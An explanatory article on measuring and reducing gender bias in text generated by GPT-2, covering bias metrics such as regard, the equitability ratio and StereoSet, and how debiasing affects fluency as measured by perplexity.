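# Reducing gender bias in text generated by GPT-2, and what it costs in fluency

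## GPT-2 and the gender bias in the text it writes

GPT-2 is a family of English language models that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. A language model estimates which word is likely to come next in a text, and it can write by repeatedly adding a word to a prompt, the opening text that the user supplies. Within months of the first release, researchers found that GPT-2 continues a sentence about a woman differently from the same sentence about a man, often in stereotyped ways. Many attempts at debiasing followed. Debiasing means changing a model, its training or the way it generates text in order to reduce bias, in this case gender bias. Some of these changes also make the writing worse, producing sentences that are ungrammatical or stray from the prompt.

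GPT-2 is far weaker than the systems in general use in 2026, but people still use it. The small version was downloaded 10.1 million times in one month of mid-2026, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the model's page on a website for sharing open models. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, put the figure for May 2021 at 526,000. These counts do not show how many downloads were for research, but GPT-2 suits researchers because anyone can obtain its weights, the numbers set during training, and change them. Experiments also need little computing power. In *StylePTB*, Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2021) needed only one to four hours on a single graphics processor to retrain GPT-2 small to rewrite sentences. Researchers who test a new method on GPT-2 can also easily compare it with years of earlier results on the same model.

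### How GPT-2 generates text

GPT-2 works with tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary holds 50,257 of them, and it can take up to 1,024 into account at once. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it on about 8 million web documents, which they collected by following links that users of the forum Reddit had posted and others had voted up. Nobody labelled the text. The training task was to predict each token from the ones before it, so that the probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

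$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

At each step the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(x_i=v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})=\frac{\exp(u_v/T)}{\sum_{w}\exp(u_w/T)}$$

Here $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the first token's probability to 87%. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising the logit of one token lowers the probability of all the others.

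A program has to pick a token from this distribution. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, so every run yields the same continuation. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text and repeats. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared such procedures on GPT-2 large. They found that searching for the most probable continuation tends to end in loops; one example repeats the name of a Mexican university until the text stops. Sampling from the full distribution made the text incoherent, because tens of thousands of tokens are each very improbable but together hold enough probability that the program regularly draws one.

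Two common remedies cut off this tail. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, so the set grows when many words would fit and shrinks when few would. Under any form of sampling, the same prompt gives different text each time, so a single sexist continuation is weak evidence about the model, and tests of bias need hundreds or thousands of continuations.

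### Sizes, fine-tuning and perplexity

The versions differ mainly in their numbers of layers (the processing stages that text passes through) and parameters (or weights). For OpenAI's own four models, the third column below uses the parameter counts OpenAI gives. Older studies repeat the slightly lower counts that Radford and colleagues had published.

| Version | Layers | Parameters | Count in older papers |
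|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 6 | 82 million | – |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 124 million | 117 million |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 355 million | 345 million |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 774 million | 762 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,558 million | 1,542 million |

Hugging Face, the company that runs the model-sharing site, made DistilGPT-2 by distillation, which means training a student model to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher model. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-2 small.

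Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts chosen for some purpose. It adjusts the existing weights, so the model keeps much of what it learned before. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium* page, the model's bias will also affect every fine-tuned version. That is a reasonable assumption for anyone who fine-tunes GPT-2 for an unrelated task, but fine-tuning on suitable text is also one of the main ways to reduce the bias.

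Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(X)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every token of a passage a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues measured 29.41 for GPT-2 small and 18.34 for the XL version. For GPT-2 large, also on WikiText-2, Hugging Face obtained 19.44 after cutting the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when the blocks overlapped by half, which gave the model more preceding text to predict from. Because the result depends on such details, perplexities from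 different papers are often not comparable. Researchers on debiasing use perplexity both to check how well the changed model still predicts human writing and to score the changed model's own text with a second model.

### "The man worked as", "The woman worked as"

Hugging Face's page for GPT-2 medium includes a small demonstration, with five continuations of each prompt. The sentences break off because the program stopped at a fixed length.

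| "The man worked as a …" | "The woman worked as a …" |
|---|---|
| security guard in a military | social worker in a children |
| salesman in Mexico and eventually | marketing manager, and her |
| supervisor at the department for | customer service agent in a |
| cleaner for the same corporation | cleaner for the same corporation |
| barman and was involved | barista and was involved |

Both runs used the same random seed, so they differed only in one word of the prompt. Changing that word did not affect the generated text in the fourth row, and in the fifth it only replaced a barman with a barista.

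Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, made this kind of comparison systematic. They wrote five openings about occupation, such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ earned money by", and five about respect, such as "XYZ was known for". They replaced XYZ with "The woman", "The man" or a phrase for one of four groups defined by race or sexual orientation, and sampled 500 continuations from GPT-2 small for each group and each type of opening.

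Sheng and colleagues needed a better way to score the results than sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text's language is. Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. The researchers therefore introduced regard, a judgement of whether a text presents a person or group as well or poorly thought of. Three annotators labelled 360 generated sentences with the group's name hidden, and the researchers used these labels to train a classifier that could score the remaining text automatically.

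With the occupation openings, the continuations about women were more often negative than those about men, and "prostitute" came up frequently. With the respect openings, the continuations about men were more often negative. The direction of the gender gap, the measured difference between the two sets of texts, therefore depended on the prompt's topic. The classifier was rough, labeling a little under 80% of the sentences correctly on a test set of only 30. The most quoted examples from the paper, a man who sells cars at Wal-Mart and a woman who works as a prostitute, come from GPT-2 medium and illustrate the problem but don't measure it.

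Using a larger version of GPT-2 does not seem to remove gender bias. OpenAI reported no statistically significant difference between GPT-2 large and XL in its tests for gender, racial and religious bias.

### Three things that go by the name of gender bias

Studies of GPT-2 use "gender bias" to mean differences in content or regard between texts about men and texts about women, or unequal numbers of such texts. A model can have one of these biases without the others, and a method that removes one may leave the others in place.

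The largest body of evidence concerns content. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-2 small at its default settings to generate 7,000 continuations each of "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a", then used software to extract the job titles. Eight jobs made up half of the results for women, compared with sixteen for men. More than 90% of the prostitutes were women, and more than 90% of the software engineers were men. Only writer, reporter and sales representative were roughly neutral.

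Kirk and colleagues also compared the results with US labour statistics for 2019, looking at gender and ethnicity together. For most occupations, the model's output mirrored the skew in the real workforce, and where it differed, it tended to be closer to parity. The model therefore needs less correction if the goal is to describe the American workforce than if the word "woman" should have no influence on the job.

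As a simple correction for content, Lyu and colleagues generated 50 continuations of "The man worked as" and 50 of "The woman worked as", and found 21 of the first set and 28 of the second to be biased. A caption in the paper attributes these counts to human annotators, but the appendix describes a mechanical rule. Under that rule, a sentence was biased if its occupation phrase contained one of the 1,000 words closest to "man" or "woman" in GloVe, a system that places words with similar uses near each other. With only 50 sentences per prompt, the difference could well be due to chance.

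They then replaced the occupations in the 49 biased sentences with ones drawn at random from all 100 continuations, and two people rated the change. In one sentence a woman's job changed from nurse to construction worker, and in another a man's changed from security guard to receptionist. The raters found 22 of the 49 sentences significantly less biased, 5 slightly less biased and 22 little changed, and none got worse. This is a modest success for a method that uses no knowledge of stereotypes. Some sentences may have stayed biased because the replacements came from GPT-2's own continuations, which included the stereotyped jobs. The raters judged only bias, so the experiment doesn't measure how the replacements affected the quality of the sentences.

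Equal regard for women and men would not rule out stereotypes in the text. Yeo and Chen (2020), in *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation*, point out that "worked as a nurse" and "worked as a doctor" both express positive regard. A model that made every woman a nurse and every man a doctor could therefore pass a regard test. Conversely, regard can differ even when the job is the same, because one sentence can present a person as competent and another can present a person as a nuisance.

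GPT-2 writes about one gender more often than the other even when the prompt mentions neither. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) used openings from Wikipedia articles about professions, such as "An animator is an artist who", and counted how many continuations contained male or female words. Their equitability ratio divides the smaller count by the larger, so 1 means equal counts. GPT-2 small averaged 0.561 over the groups of professions, or about 56 texts about one gender for every 100 about the other, and DistilGPT-2 averaged 0.508. In the most unequal group, the ratios were 0.311 and 0.199. The ratio doesn't measure which jobs the women had or how the text described them.

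### Why debiasing can cost fluency

GPT-2 is trained only to give high probability to the next token of human-written text, and perplexity measures how well it does this, with lower values being better. When human writers mention men and women unequally, a model that reproduces the imbalance predicts their text better. Suppose "she" follows some opening in 80% of human texts and "he" in the other 20%. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average perplexity of about 1.65 at that position. If debiasing moves both probabilities to 50%, the perplexity rises to 2, although "he" and "she" make equally good sentences. Some of the increase in perplexity measured after debiasing is of this kind, and a reader would never notice it.

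When a method lowers the probability of "nurse", the probability of other tokens has to rise. If "driver" and "teacher" become more likely, the sentence reads as well as before. If a crude intervention spreads the probability over the thousands of tokens that do not fit, readers notice, because the result resembles the incoherent text that Holtzman and colleagues got from sampling the full distribution. An odd token also becomes part of the context for the next prediction, so one bad draw makes further ones more likely.

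Methods that change the weights also risk damaging the model's grammar, because the weights that produce job titles also produce grammar. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on fewer than 700 examples of sentences rewritten to stress an adjective, and for one test sentence it produced "other applications" followed by the word "applications" five more times. On a task closer to debiasing, inserting a given piece of information into a sentence, raters gave the fine-tuned model 2.15 out of 5 for clarity and grammar, compared with 5 for sentences written by people.

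None of this makes a loss of fluency inevitable. Radford and colleagues noted that even their largest model had not fully fitted its training data and that its predictions were still improving with more training, so fine-tuning on good human text may restore some of the fluency lost to debiasing. But a low gender gap alone is a poor target because, as Yeo and Chen observe, a model that wrote the same sentence after every prompt would be perfectly fair by their definition but useless. They suggest making the model as useful as possible while keeping its bias within a set limit.

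## How to measure the gender gap in generated text

To measure the gender gap, a researcher chooses prompts, fixes the sampling settings, generates several texts per prompt, scores them, compares the scores for women and men, and repeats the procedure to see how much the result varies. Choices at every step can change the size of the measured gap or reverse its direction, so researchers testing a debiasing method should make the same choices for the original and debiased models.

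### Choosing prompts

The simplest prompts are paired templates, short openings that are identical except that one uses "The woman" and the other "The man", as in Sheng and colleagues' study. Any systematic difference between the continuations must therefore come from that word. But these templates have narrow coverage. Sheng and colleagues used only ten openings, and a result from so few may depend on their wording. Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, warn that handpicked prompts can misrepresent how biased a model is with more natural ones, and can miss biases that nobody thought to look for.

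The Bias in Open-Ended Language Generation Dataset (BOLD) contains 23,679 sentence beginnings from English Wikipedia, each six to nine words long. Two parts concern gender. The 10,195 profession prompts, such as "A flight nurse is a registered", mostly leave the model free to write about a man, a woman or nobody in particular. The 3,204 gender prompts are about American actors and actresses, as in "It wasn't until 1962 that Alice Faye". BOLD's creators kept to one profession for these prompts so that differences between men's and women's jobs would not affect the comparison.

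BOLD's gender prompts are not paired, however. Each comes from a different sentence about a different person, so the continuations may differ because the sentences were about different things. The researchers replaced names with "Person" before scoring the texts so that the names would not affect a classifier's scores, but the prompts given to GPT-2 still contained them. BOLD is also limited to English and may carry over Wikipedia's biases, as the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes. It is less suited than templates to isolating the effect of a gendered word, but better for checking whether the effect also appears in ordinary prose.

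### Fixing the sampling settings

Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling control how often the model picks an improbable word, which affects bias as well as fluency. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried 25 settings on GPT-2 small, generating 100 texts per prompt at each setting. As they raised the temperature, the share of texts with negative regard rose from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. The gap shrank from 11.0 to 4.8 percentage points, which would look like an improvement to a researcher who measured only the gap, but both groups fared worse.

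For some other groups, changing the setting reversed which group the model favoured. With nucleus sampling, GPT-2 favoured Christians over Muslims or the other way round, depending on whether the share of probability was below or above roughly 0.65. Comparing a debiased model at one setting with an original model at another can therefore make debiasing appear to work when it had no effect. This is often hard to rule out in earlier work. Dhamala and colleagues checked ten fairness papers for their settings and found that three gave none, including those by Sheng and colleagues and by Yeo and Chen.

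Smaller gaps take more texts to detect. If the true rate of negative texts is 30% for each gender, chance alone will produce a measured gap of up to about 6 percentage points in 95% of runs with 500 texts per gender. Texts from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so ten texts from each of 50 prompts are less informative than one text from each of 500.

Repeating the generation with new random seeds shows how much of a result is noise. Gupta and colleagues reported this margin for their equitability ratios as ±0.014 for the GPT-2 small average and ±0.028 for the most unequal group of professions under DistilGPT-2. In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) generated five texts per BOLD prompt but ran each experiment only once, so readers cannot tell whether a small difference between two of their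 methods is real.

### Counting texts about women and men

If the prompts mention no gender, one can start by counting the texts about men and the texts about women. Gender polarity measures how strongly a text's words are associated with either gender. In the simplest version, Dhamala and colleagues counted words from two lists of nine words each, such as "he", "himself" and "boys" or "she", "herself" and "girls". They classed a text as male if it had more male words, female if it had more female words, and neutral if it had neither. This method misses gendered words not on the lists, such as "actress" and "father".

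A second version uses word vectors, the lists of numbers with which systems such as GloVe represent words. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a gender direction $\vec g$. The polarity of a word with vector $\vec w_i$ is then

$$b_i=\frac{\vec w_i\cdot\vec g}{\lVert\vec w_i\rVert\,\lVert\vec g\rVert}$$

which is close to 1 for words near "she" and close to −1 for words near "he". The text as a whole takes the score of its most strongly gendered word:

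$$\text{Gender-Max}=b_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i|b_i|$$

A text counts as female if its score is 0.25 or more, male if it is −0.25 or less, and neutral otherwise. On a sample of 1,020 texts, Gender-Max agreed with crowd workers' labels 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the word lists.

Ordinary word vectors place "nurse" closer to "she" than to "he", so a text about nursing could count as female without mentioning a woman. Dhamala and colleagues used vectors from which other researchers had removed such associations. Gupta and colleagues caution that these vectors still contain some gender information, even for neutral words.

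With $m$ male and $f$ female texts, the equitability ratio is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{m}{f},\frac{f}{m}\right)$$

If a model produces 200 male and 120 female texts, the two fractions are 1.67 and 0.6, and the ratio is the smaller, 0.6. Swapping the counts would give the same ratio, so the counts should appear beside it. The table below gives the ratio for the Gender-Max counts that Dhamala and colleagues published for four large groups of professions, and for the original Wikipedia sentences.

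| Professions | GPT-2: male | GPT-2: female | GPT-2 ratio | Wikipedia ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 146 | 19 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Arts and entertainment | 338 | 156 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Industry and manufacturing | 102 | 45 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Healthcare and medicine | 43 | 68 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

GPT-2's sentences were less evenly split between male and female than Wikipedia's in arts and industry, but more evenly split in healthcare. In industry, GPT-2 had more male sentences, while Wikipedia had slightly more female ones. Dhamala and colleagues advise against treating Wikipedia as a fair baseline because it has its own biases.

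These ratios are calculated from only 917 of GPT-2's 10,034 texts in the four groups, because the rest were neither male nor female. With so few texts, five more female ones in science and technology would have raised that group's ratio from 0.13 to 0.16. The ratios also vary between studies. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment with the same prompts, GPT-2 small's ratio for the most unequal group was more than twice as high.

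Pooling the professions before calculating the ratio can conceal a large bias. If one group had 100 male and 10 female texts and another had the reverse, the pooled ratio would be 1, although each group's ratio would be 0.1. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by calculating a ratio for each group and reporting both the average and the lowest. Even equal counts within a group can hide stereotyped content. If a model wrote about 100 men and 100 women in film but made the men directors and the women their assistants, the ratio would still be 1.

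### Comparing regard, sentiment and toxicity

To compare how texts treat women and men, researchers run a classifier on every text and subtract the average for one gender from the average for the other:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}s(x)-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}s(x)$$

Here $F$ and $M$ are the sets of texts generated from female and male prompts, and $s(x)$ is the classifier's score. If $s(x)$ is 1 for a negative text and 0 for any other, $\Delta$ is the difference between the shares of negative texts in $F$ and $M$. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the two averages, so that 1 means no gap. The choice matters when the scores are low. Toxicity rates of 2% and 1% give a difference of one percentage point and a ratio of 2, while rates of 40% and 39% give the same difference but a ratio of 1.03.

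Regard is the most direct of the three usual scores because it measures the attitude towards the person or group rather than the tone of the sentence. Sheng and colleagues show how it can differ from sentiment with two examples. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard, and "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has the opposite. They trained their first regard classifier on only 212 sentences, but Tong and colleagues used a version trained on 1,700 labelled examples.

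With BOLD's gender prompts, Dhamala and colleagues found negative regard in 33.0% of GPT-2's texts about actresses and 27.9% of those about actors. The temperature experiment found the opposite, with a higher negative share for men. Averaging over different kinds of prompts can therefore hide gaps. In Sheng and colleagues' results, openings about occupation and about respect gave opposite gaps, which could cancel out in a single average.

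Many researchers measure sentiment with VADER, a program that adds up scores for individual words, adjusts them for context and returns a number between −1 and 1. Its scores correlated at 0.69 with people's judgements of regard for openings about respect, but at only 0.54 for openings about occupation, where job stereotypes are most likely to appear. The BOLD study used a cut-off of −0.5 for "negative" and the study of sampling settings used −0.25, so their percentages are not comparable.

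Toxicity classifiers detect insults, threats and other abusive language. In the BOLD study, fewer than 0.5% of texts were toxic, and on a hand-labelled sample the classifier missed about a third of the texts that people judged toxic. A gap based on so few texts can easily be due to chance. Toxic texts also don't always insult the person in the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues cite a continuation in which a bride is raped, and the classifier gave it a toxicity score of 0.98 out of 1. They suggest adding prompts that start with the unwelcome trait, such as "Math is difficult for", and checking which gender the model supplies.

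The gender gap in toxicity can shrink because toxicity falls overall. If a method halves the rates from 4% for texts about women and 2% for texts about men to 2% and 1%, the gap falls from two percentage points to one, but texts about women are still twice as likely to be toxic. The lower toxicity is an improvement, but it is not evidence of more equal treatment. Reporting the rate for each gender would make this clear. It would also show when a higher temperature has narrowed the gap by making texts about both genders worse.

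Debiasing can damage a model's grammar, so the classifiers need to work on badly written sentences too. Dhamala and colleagues tested this in their study of sampling settings. On 164 texts that people had rated as low in quality, the correlation between classifier and human labels was 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment. When they scrambled good sentences by swapping half the words, the share classified as negative in regard fell from 23.9% to 21.7%. This drop is small, but it means a method that makes text less coherent could appear to reduce bias slightly when it hasn't.

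### Comparing next-token probabilities

All the scores so far require finished texts. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, call a difference in such texts global bias, and distinguish it from local bias, a difference in the probabilities that the model gives to the next token. A common measure of local bias is the Hellinger distance. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same vocabulary, it is

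$$H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_{v}\left(\sqrt{P(v)}-\sqrt{Q(v)}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no token has a positive probability in both. Suppose a model could continue "The woman worked as a" and "The man worked as a" with only three occupations:

| Next token | After "woman" | After "man" | Squared difference of the roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.153 |
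| doctor | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.107 |
| teacher | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.260. The square root of that sum is 0.510, and dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives a distance of 0.36. Tong and colleagues multiply the distance by 100, so it would appear as 36 in their tables.

The Hellinger distance needs neither a classifier nor random sampling, so it is always the same for a given model and set of prompts. But it treats all differences between the distributions as bias, including those that grammar or meaning requires. A model that continues one prompt with "waitress" and the other with "waiter" gets a larger distance, although the jobs are the same. The distance also compares the two prompts only with each other, so it would be 0 if debiasing gave both the same distribution, even one with a 90% chance of "nurse". And because it covers a single step, it does not detect stereotypes that appear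 later in the sentence.

Combining the prompts can hide bias here too. Yang and colleagues' formula for local bias adds up the differences in a token's probability over all the prompt pairs before taking the absolute value. If "nurse" is more likely for women after one opening and for men after another, the differences can cancel out. Calculating a distance for each pair and then averaging avoids this.

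### The stereotype score

StereoSet is a test of which sentences a model finds more probable. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, collected 16,995 items about gender, profession, race and religion from crowd workers in the United States. One item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (stereotypical), "determined" (anti-stereotypical) and "fish" (unrelated). For GPT-2, the researchers put each option into the blank and calculate the average log-probability per token of the whole sentence. With $N$ items, the stereotype score is

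$$SS=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\ell(\text{stereotype}_j)>\ell(\text{anti-stereotype}_j)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is that average and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Nadeem and colleagues calculate the score separately for each target term, such as "mother", and then average over the terms. They take 50 as unbiased. The unrelated option serves only for the language-modelling score, a measure of quality.

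On the fill-in-the-blank items from all four domains, GPT-2 small scored 60.4, medium 62.9 and large 63.9. StereoSet also has items in which the model chooses the next sentence. GPT-2's own probabilities worked poorly for these, so Nadeem and colleagues trained an extra classifier on 9.5 million examples from Wikipedia. Tong and colleagues leave these items out because the added classifier changes the model under test.

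The score counts only which sentence is more probable, so a preference of 51 to 49 counts the same as one of 99 to 1. A model could also score 50 by giving the stereotypical sentence a much higher probability in half the items and a much lower one in the other half. The model doesn't generate any text during the test, so both sentences may be ones it would almost never produce.

StereoSet's test items have serious faults. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) checked random samples of them against a list of possible faults and found that only 6% of the fill-in-the-blank items, and none of the next-sentence items, were free of faults. Ignoring basic problems such as spelling and grammar raised these figures only to 10% and 9%. The item quoted in the paper's title is meant to test for a racial stereotype, but it opens with "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon"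 and continues with a sentence about an exchange student.

Blodgett and colleagues object to an item that asks whether a mother is "caring" or "mean". It compares two traits, but the harmful stereotype is that mothers are more caring than fathers, and testing for that would require changing the person and keeping the trait the same. They also object that nobody has justified 50% as the ideal, and that the score comes without a test of statistical significance. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem with the example "The chef made ___ food". A sensible model should rate "delicious" as more likely than "disgusting", but the score counts that as bias.

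CrowS-Pairs, a similar benchmark with 1,508 sentence pairs, reduces the effect of some words being more common than others. The two sentences in each pair mention different groups, and the benchmark scores only the words they share. Blodgett and colleagues consider this an improvement, but they found only 3% of the pairs free of faults, and they point out that scoring only the shared words would hide a general preference for male pronouns.

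StereoSet remains in use, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes it as a foundational work. Because the original and debiased models are tested on the same faulty items, a large change in the score does show that debiasing altered something. Determining whether the model has become less stereotyped requires examining the text it generates.

### How much the choices change the verdict

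Akyürek and colleagues tested how much the result for a single model depends on the procedure. They generated 20 continuations per prompt with GPT-2 and divided the average toxicity for female prompts by the average for male prompts. They did this for BOLD and for templates such as "The woman is the most", and varied the length of the continuations.

| New tokens | Ratio with BOLD | Ratio with templates |
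|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| 40 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| 50 | 1.43 | 1.23 |

With ten generated tokens, a researcher might report almost no gap using BOLD but a considerable one using the templates. With fifty tokens, BOLD gives the larger gap. Sentiment in the same BOLD texts differed little between women and men at almost any length.

Other choices reversed the direction of the gap. On BOLD with ten tokens, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 changed the result from more toxicity for women to more for men. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one, the ratio ranged from 0.82 to 1.65 depending on the length and the number of candidates.

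The choice of classifier can matter just as much. For the larger model GPT-3, one toxicity classifier gave a ratio of 1.83 on BOLD and another gave 0.85, at the same temperature and length. For GPT-2, two sentiment tools gave 1.03 and 0.94, but this is weaker evidence because both figures are close to 1 and, according to the paper, one of the tools was trained on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

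Still, all ten ratios in the table above are greater than 1, which is better evidence of a gap than any one of them alone. Akyürek and colleagues recommend reporting a grid, with a row for each combination of prompt set and sampling settings and a column for each measure and classifier, plus human ratings of some of the texts. Anyone proposing a debiasing method would fill in the grid twice, before and after applying the method. A method that narrows the gap in most cells has much stronger support than one tested with a single combination.

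### The limit to two genders

Nearly all of these measures compare only women and men. BOLD has only actors and actresses, and gender polarity places every word on a line between "he" and "she". Yeo and Chen wanted to include "they" as a singular pronoun, but GPT-2 treated it as plural and did not continue "They worked as" with one person's job. Gupta and colleagues kept to two genders because language models often represent non-binary people too poorly for a meaningful analysis, and Yang and colleagues did so because of the available datasets. A model with an equitability ratio of 1 and no difference in regard may therefore still produce demeaning text about non-binary people, or never mention them.

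## How to measure fluency and relevance

Researchers who test a debiasing method measure text quality as well as the gender gap. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is, and relevance is how well a continuation fits its prompt. Researchers usually measure fluency with perplexity, but they use that name for two different calculations, which can give opposite results for the same model.

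### Two kinds of perplexity

Held-out perplexity measures how poorly the debiased model predicts human-written text outside its training data, such as WikiText-2. Generated-text perplexity measures how improbable the debiased model's own text is under a second model, the scorer. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-2 large as the scorer and labelled the result "fluency", while Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 XL.

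Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, set the two formulas side by side. Applied to debiasing, with $P$ for human text, $Q$ for the debiased model, $R$ for the scorer and $L$ for the number of tokens in each text, they are

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{held-out}}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[-\log Q(x)\right]\right)\qquad \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{generated}}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[-\log R(x)\right]\right)$$

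where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts from the source in its subscript. In the first formula the text stays the same and only the model changes, so a lower value always means better prediction of that text. In the second, debiasing changes the text itself.

Held-out perplexity rises when debiasing damages the weights and makes ordinary sentences less probable, including kinds of sentences the model no longer generates. It has no sampling noise because it involves no sampling. But since the model generates nothing during the test, held-out perplexity can miss faults that appear only in generation, such as loops. Generated-text perplexity is measured on the text readers will see, at the sampling settings in use, and rises when that text contains odd words or broken grammar.

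Gupta and colleagues compared Hugging Face's DistilGPT-2 with a version they had distilled themselves, neither of them debiased. Held-out perplexity and generated-text perplexity ranked the two models in opposite orders. Hugging Face's model had the better held-out perplexity, 39.25 against 40.88, but the worse generated-text perplexity, 122.9 against 80.6.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

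Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the four tokens of a short sentence:

| Token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| a | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| teacher | 0.05 | 2.996 |

The last column averages 1.380, so the perplexity is $e^{1.380}$, or 3.98. If debiasing halved the probability of "teacher", the perplexity would rise by 19%, to 4.73. In a text of 100 tokens, halving one token's probability would raise the perplexity by only 0.7%. Single words therefore have a large effect on the perplexity of short continuations, which most tests of gender bias use. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) also lists sensitivity to length among the reasons not to rely on perplexity alone.

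The model's loss per token is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens. If perplexity rises by a fraction $r$, the loss per token rises by $\ln(1+r)$, and the geometric mean of the token probabilities is divided by $1+r$.

| Rise in perplexity | Added loss per token | Fall in typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.095 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.405 | 33% |
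| 100% | 0.693 | 50% |

Percentage rises in perplexity are easier to compare across models than rises in points, because a rise of two points is 10% for a model that starts at 20 but only 5% for one that starts at 40. GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 25.17 on WikiText-2 in Gupta and colleagues' test, so a 10% rise would take it to 27.7.

A percentage rise in perplexity does not show which tokens became less probable. A 10% rise could mean that every token became 9% less probable, which hardly anyone would notice. It could also mean that 49 tokens in every 50 kept their probabilities and the fiftieth became 117 times less probable. If the fiftieth token is always a gendered pronoun, debiasing has probably gone too far, but the grammar may be intact.

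### Where perplexity misleads

Repetitive text can get an excellent generated-text perplexity even when it makes no sense. Franca and Tong showed this with a generator that needs no training and repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages, in order of frequency. The output begins with "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and". Its perplexity was 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web pages and 35.3 for an ordinary trained language model. This is probably because each text was 1,024 tokens long, so the scorer could predict the second pass through the list from the first. When Franca and Tong drew tokens at random from the 64 most common, which leaves no pattern to copy, the perplexity was 99.9.

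The formula explains why this is possible. The average negative log-probability of generated text is the sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[-\log R(x)\right]=H(Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how varied the model's texts are. The second measures how far the model's distribution is from the scorer's. Generated-text perplexity can therefore fall because the text has become less varied or because it has become more like the scorer's. It is lowest for a model that always writes the text the scorer rates most probable.

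Bland text also gets low perplexity scores. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), GPT-2 gave human writing a perplexity of 23.7 and the smooth output of a newer model, Mistral-7B, only 9.0. GPT-2 also gives its own writing lower scores than human writing. In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured 35.1 for human texts and 22.9 for paragraphs that GPT-2 had written on the same subjects. A debiased model's score should therefore stay close to the original model's, and a large fall in perplexity is as suspect as a large rise.

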